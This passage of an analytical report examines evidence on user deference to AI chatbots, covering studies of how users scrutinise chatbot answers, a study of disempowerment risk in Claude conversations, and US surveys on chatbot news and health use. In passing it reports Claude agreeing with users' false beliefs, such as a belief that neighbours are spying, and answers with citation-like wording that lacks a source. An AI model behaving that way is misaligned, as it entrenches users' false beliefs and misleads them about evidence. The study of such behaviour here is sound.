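Conversation records and repeated surveys cover far more people than these studies, often over longer periods. But records contain only what users typed after an answer, and surveys contain only what people report about their habits and opinions, so researchers have to infer whether people are deferring to AI on more things.

### How Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies

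Biswas and Lin used two collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025, and the analysis covers those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to let researchers keep. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations. The data therefore exclude any answer the user didn't reply to, whether they left because it convinced them or because they didn't believe it.

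A language model sorted each reply into one of four categories. Suppose a chatbot tells Nora she can take her painkiller with her blood pressure tablets. If she replies "Are you sure?" or asks for a source, she is checking. If she objects that her doctor told her not to combine them, she is challenging, because she has offered a competing answer. If she asks how many she can take a day, she is accepting. The fourth category, "not qualifying", applies when the answer contained nothing to check or the reply didn't engage with it. A bare "ok" can fall into this category because it is ambiguous.

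About three quarters of the pairs qualified, and in 28.7% of those the user checked or challenged the answer. To test the model's labels, one person reviewed 650 pairs without seeing them. The reviewer agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels, and 92% of both the challenging and not-qualifying labels. With only one reviewer, we don't know how often two people would agree on whether a user was checking an answer or challenging it.

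Biswas and Lin don't report the correct labels for the mislabelled replies. If the reviewed samples were typical, the true rate of scrutiny would be at least about 29%, if none of the replies wrongly labelled accepting or not qualifying were scrutiny, and at most about 41%, if all of them were. This uncertainty would matter less for a trend if the model made the same errors every year. But if users began to express doubt in ways the model didn't recognise, scrutiny would appear to fall.

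Even when a conversation is correctly labeled as accepting, the user may not have believed the answer, because users can check it outside the chat. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, 58% of adults who had used AI for advice about their physical health followed up with a doctor or another provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Some of these people would have needed an appointment anyway, so the figures don't measure how many were checking the AI's advice. But they do show that many users seek professional care after a conversation, which the transcript doesn't record.

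Users who question an answer may still believe it. A user who asks for a source and gets one may believe the answer more firmly than someone who never asked. A user who asks the chatbot whether it is sure is still relying on the chatbot for confirmation.

### Appeals to authority in the answers

Biswas and Lin also searched the qualifying answers for appeals to research, experts, reports or other outside authorities. They found such language in 31.9% of the answers and a written-out web address in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The search relied on lists of phrases, and when a reviewer checked about 20 of the flagged answers, only 67% contained an appeal to authority. At that rate, the search correctly identified appeals in about 21% of answers, which lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. The gap is still large, but users may have seen links that the saved records don't include. Perplexity,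 for example, stores its sources separately from the text. About 10% of its answers contained wording that resembled a citation, and about 40% of those had no stored source.

In these records, users questioned answers slightly more when the answers sounded well supported. Biswas and Lin compared how often users checked or challenged an answer with how often they accepted it, allowing for the topic, the length of the answer and the model. When an answer appealed to authority, the ratio of checking to accepting was 18% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 7% higher. When an answer included web addresses, these ratios were 73% and 86% higher, in an analysis with less detailed controls for the model.

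These results seem to conflict with experiments in which citations increased trust, but they don't show that citing sources makes people suspicious. The links weren't assigned at random. Chatbots may cite sources mostly on disputed subjects, where users are more inclined to argue, and may give more links to users who have already asked for evidence. A link also gives a sceptical user something specific to dispute.

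In ShareChat, the ratio of users challenging answers to accepting them was 50% higher when the answers included visible reasoning text, while in WildChat it was 14% lower. If researchers combine the two collections to look for a trend, a change in the mix could therefore look like a change in how users respond to reasoning.

### Whether one doubt leads to another

In the conversation records, users who had just scrutinised an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinise the next one than users who had just accepted an answer. Questioning one answer may make users more careful about the next. But the difference could also arise because some users are sceptical throughout a conversation, or because the chatbot keeps making mistakes.

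To separate these explanations, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, keeping the number of checks the same. Before the shuffle, users checked 21.9% of the time after checking and 8.2% of the time after accepting, a gap of nearly 14 points. After the shuffle, the gap was still about 11 points, so only about three points depended on the order. For challenges, the gap was about 25 points before the shuffle and 18 after it.

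A second method compares replies only with others in the same conversation. Overall, scrutiny of one reply went with a 2.9-point lower chance of scrutiny of the next, but the method has a known bias in short conversations. If a conversation has two replies and the user scrutinised only one, that reply must be above the conversation's average and the other below it, which makes scrutiny of one reply appear to reduce scrutiny of the other. In conversations with at least ten qualifying replies, where the bias is smaller, scrutiny of one reply went with a 3.9-point higher chance of scrutiny of the next. Users may therefore become a little more watchful after questioning a reply, but most of the difference is between conversations.

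In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in this group (14.0%) than those that began with writing (5.2%). If programmers moved from general chatbots to specialised coding tools, the share of answers that users checked or challenged in the remaining records would probably fall, even if nobody had become more deferential.

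Biswas and Lin's 28.7% is an average over the whole period from 2023 to 2025. They didn't ask whether scrutiny had changed during that time, so the figure could serve as a baseline but isn't evidence of a trend.

### Treating Claude as an authority

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more explicit signs that users were handing over their judgement. They mainly studied what they call situational disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation with an AI leads someone to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values. They mostly measured the potential for this, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards.

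They distinguish disempowerment from deference, which they don't regard as a problem in itself. Children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, often rightly. Whether deference disempowers someone depends on where it leads. A person can also be disempowered without deferring. If a user is wrongly convinced that her neighbours are spying on her and a chatbot agrees, she has kept her own opinion, but the false belief is now harder to give up. Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality by agreeing with them in this way.

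Deference is closer to what Sharma and colleagues call authority projection, in which a user treats an AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance. It is one of four factors that they thought might make disempowerment more likely, and they rated it on a four-level scale.

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer with whom she can freely disagree | |
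| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than her own | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

The moderate level is fairly close to deference, but the severe level adds submission, which is a different attitude. A person can accept every answer a chatbot gives about medicines without thinking it is divine. The scale also depends on what users type. If Nora asks about her painkiller, reads the answer and takes the tablet, she has deferred completely, but her conversation would probably get the lowest rating. The scale will therefore miss most people who defer without saying so.

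Sharma and colleagues applied their scales to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

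About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Severe authority projection was much rarer than severe vulnerability, but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Cases this rare are hard to count accurately. If one conversation in 5,000 showed severe authority projection and the model wrongly flagged one in 5,000 of the others, about half of the flags would be wrong.

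Sharma and colleagues grouped 539 conversations by the role the user had given the AI. The most common role was an expert, mentor or adviser. In the next most common group, users had put themselves above the AI, for instance by requiring it to call them "Master". These were surprising mistakes, because the scale was supposed to find users who put the AI above themselves.

Signs of potential disempowerment varied widely by subject. They appeared at a moderate or severe level in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Users who asked for moral verdicts, such as whether they had been wrong in an argument, rarely disputed Claude's answers. They were somewhat more likely to dispute its advice about what to do.

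### The rise in rated conversations

A single week can't show a trend, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed Sharma and McCain, doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long. It keeps conversations longer when users give them a thumbs up or thumbs down, so Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 of these, month by month, from late 2024 to late 2025. They rated them all using the same models and instructions.

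The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The four factors, including authority projection, also became more common as a group, especially vulnerability. Signs of actual harm, such as users regretting that they had sent a message Claude drafted, also increased, but became less common again towards the end of the period.

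Part of the rise occurred because people were rating more conversations about relationships, health and other high-risk topics. But the signs also became more common within those topics. A change in subjects might still explain more of the rise than is apparent from the figures, because each topic is broad. If people who once asked Claude for gift ideas began asking whether to leave their partners, both would still be counted under relationships.

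Sharma and colleagues consider several other explanations and can't tell which are right:

- Users may have been in more distress than before, though the researchers think a steady rise in the whole population unlikely.
- Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about problems they already had.
- More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating its answers.
- New versions of Claude may have behaved differently. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump.
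- Users may have grown more comfortable seeking advice from Claude as they gained experience with it.

Only the last of these would mean that individuals are deferring more, and even then a person could seek more advice without giving it more weight.

A better model could also raise the rate without any change in the number of conversations that show signs of potential disempowerment. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 show such signs and 400 are complaints about basic failures, such as code that doesn't run. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 50 make up 7.1% of them instead of 5%.

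Conversations with potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, so the sample would also contain more of them if satisfied users became more likely to leave a rating. Longer conversations would have a similar effect, because signs of this potential would have more chances to appear. If each exchange had a one-in-500 chance of producing a sign, about 2% of conversations with ten exchanges would contain one, compared with nearly 8% of those with 40.

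Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions to the rating models, so a later study could apply them to another random week of ordinary conversations and compare the result with December 2025. The comparison wouldn't depend on which users choose to leave ratings, but new users and new models could still affect it. Because the models rate each conversation in isolation, it also wouldn't show whether any individual had changed.

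### What Pew's repeated questions show

Surveys of random samples include people who never share or rate a conversation. Pew Research Center asked American adults about getting news from AI chatbots in August 2025 and August 2026, surveying just over 5,000 people each time. *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports the 2025 results, and *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports the 2026 results. Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter about AI, gives more figures from the same survey, including some on the AI summaries that appear above search results.

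| | Out of | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get news from chatbots often or sometimes | All adults | 9% | 15% |
| Get news from chatbots at least rarely | All adults | 25% | 35% |
| At least sometimes see chatbot news they think is inaccurate | Chatbot news users | About half | 57% |
| Find it easy to tell what is true in chatbot news | Chatbot news users | 24% | 29% |
| Find it difficult | Chatbot news users | 33% | 36% |
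| Aren't sure | Chatbot news users | 42% | 34% |
| See AI search summaries often or extremely often | All adults | 45% | 59% |
| Trust the information in the summaries at least some | Those who have seen them | 53% | 58% |
| Find the summaries extremely or very useful | Those who have seen them | About 20% | 25% |

The question about getting news from chatbots was the same in both years. For the rest of the table, the comparison depends on Pew having kept its wording. Pew changed the wording of its broader question about chatbot use after August 2024, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 33% of adults then to 49% in February 2026 was real. The share reached 51% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The two 2026 figures are comparable, but a two-point difference could easily be chance.

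None of the questions about chatbot news was directly about trust. The closest was whether people find it easy to tell what is true. More people found it easy in 2026. Slightly more also found it difficult, but that increase is small enough to be chance. The clearest change was that fewer people were unsure. Users may have formed opinions with experience, but people who find it easy to tell what is true aren't necessarily good at it.

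The group answering these questions also grew, from 25% of adults to 35%. The share who find it easy to tell what is true rose to 29%, but this doesn't show that any individual became more confident, because newcomers could account for the whole rise. If all the original users had kept getting news from chatbots and hadn't changed their opinions, the share would still have reached 29% with about 42% of newcomers finding it easy.

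The arrival of new users doesn't explain the rise in perceived inaccuracy as easily. If the original users' answers hadn't changed, about three quarters of the newcomers would have had to report seeing inaccurate news at least sometimes. In 2025, only 59% of adults under 30, the group most likely to report this, did so. So some existing users probably report more errors than they did a year earlier.

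This doesn't mean that chatbots became less accurate or that deference fell. People who use a chatbot more often have more chances to see a mistake, and they may have become better at noticing mistakes or quicker to suspect them. In 2025, only 36% of chatbot news users aged 65 and over reported seeing inaccurate news at least sometimes. They may have asked about different things than younger users did, or believed errors that younger users caught. To distinguish these possibilities, Pew would have to show people particular answers and see which ones they accept.

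### Health information

People are also using AI more for health, where errors can do more harm. In May 2026, 29% of American adults told KFF (2026) that they used AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024, as Good Morning America reported. In Pew's June survey, half of chatbot users said they used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 29% said they used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The second use matters for any study of deference because a user who accepts a chatbot's answer that no visit is needed also gives up the most reliable check on that answer.

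*AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports on an October 2025 survey of 1,096 adults, in which the research organisation NORC asked about both use of AI and trust in it. Twenty-seven percent had used AI for health information at least once. Six percent trusted AI more than their own healthcare provider, and another 15% trusted it as much. Nearly half trusted AI at least as much as what they saw on social media. Such comparisons are more informative about deference than a general question about trust, because they concern which source a person would believe if the two disagreed, although a person who trusts both equally may never have had to choose between them.

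NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reported that use had risen most among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users. It also found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. Their trust may be reasonable even if the chatbot is no more accurate for them than for anyone else, because someone with no doctor or pharmacy nearby may have no better source. For such a person, following a wrong answer might not be overreliance.

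The growth among older adults isn't limited to health. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that between April and November 2025, the share of people aged 60 and over who used AI for personal activities rose from 36% to 50%, and the share of those aged 45 to 59 rose from 50% to 66%. Average trust among users may therefore shift simply because the new users differ from earlier ones.

About half of the adults in NORC's 2025 survey said clear sourcing would make them more confident in AI health information, while a third said nothing would. Developers could therefore raise trust by adding links, even if the answers didn't improve. If Li and Aral's result holds generally, the links wouldn't have to work either. Higher trust in a survey taken after such a change wouldn't show whether people had better reasons to trust the answers.

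### Whether use is rising faster than trust

Search summaries are the only case here with figures for both use (or at least exposure) and trust in two successive years. The share of adults who often see the summaries rose by 14 percentage points, while the share of viewers who have at least some trust in them rose by five. People often see these summaries without asking for them, so more frequent exposure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone chose to rely on AI. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of adults see them at least sometimes.

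If frequent viewers trust the summaries as much as other viewers do, the share of adults who often saw summaries and trusted them at least some rose from about 24% in 2025 (45% of adults × 53%) to about 34% in 2026 (59% × 58%). If trust had stayed at 53%, the share would still have reached about 31%. So about seven of the ten extra points come from seeing summaries more often and about three from greater trust.

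The same can happen with deference. If people see twice as many AI answers and accept the same share of them, they will accept twice as many claims on AI's word, even though they give each answer no more weight than before.

These questions could also have missed changes in trust. Someone who went from trusting the summaries "some" to trusting them a great deal would be counted as trusting them at least some in both years. People also answer about AI in general, while deference is about particular claims. Nora might trust search summaries no more overall than she did last year but have begun to believe them about medicines.

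We also can't fill the gaps by combining different surveys. Among people who use AI for health information, 56% told KFF they were confident they could tell what is true. Among people who get news from chatbots, 29% told Pew it was easy to tell what is true. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults conducted that summer, found that 20% of Americans found it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. All three surveys took place within four months, so the differences probably reflect who answered and what they were asked, rather than a collapse in confidence over time.

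Pew and NORC could learn more from their standing panels. Members answer questions regularly, so some may have taken part in both years. By linking their answers, Pew could see whether those who already got news from chatbots in 2025 had changed their opinions, and whether newcomers differed from them at the start. If Pew also asked members to judge a few chatbot answers, including some wrong ones, it could test whether rising trust goes with accepting more errors.
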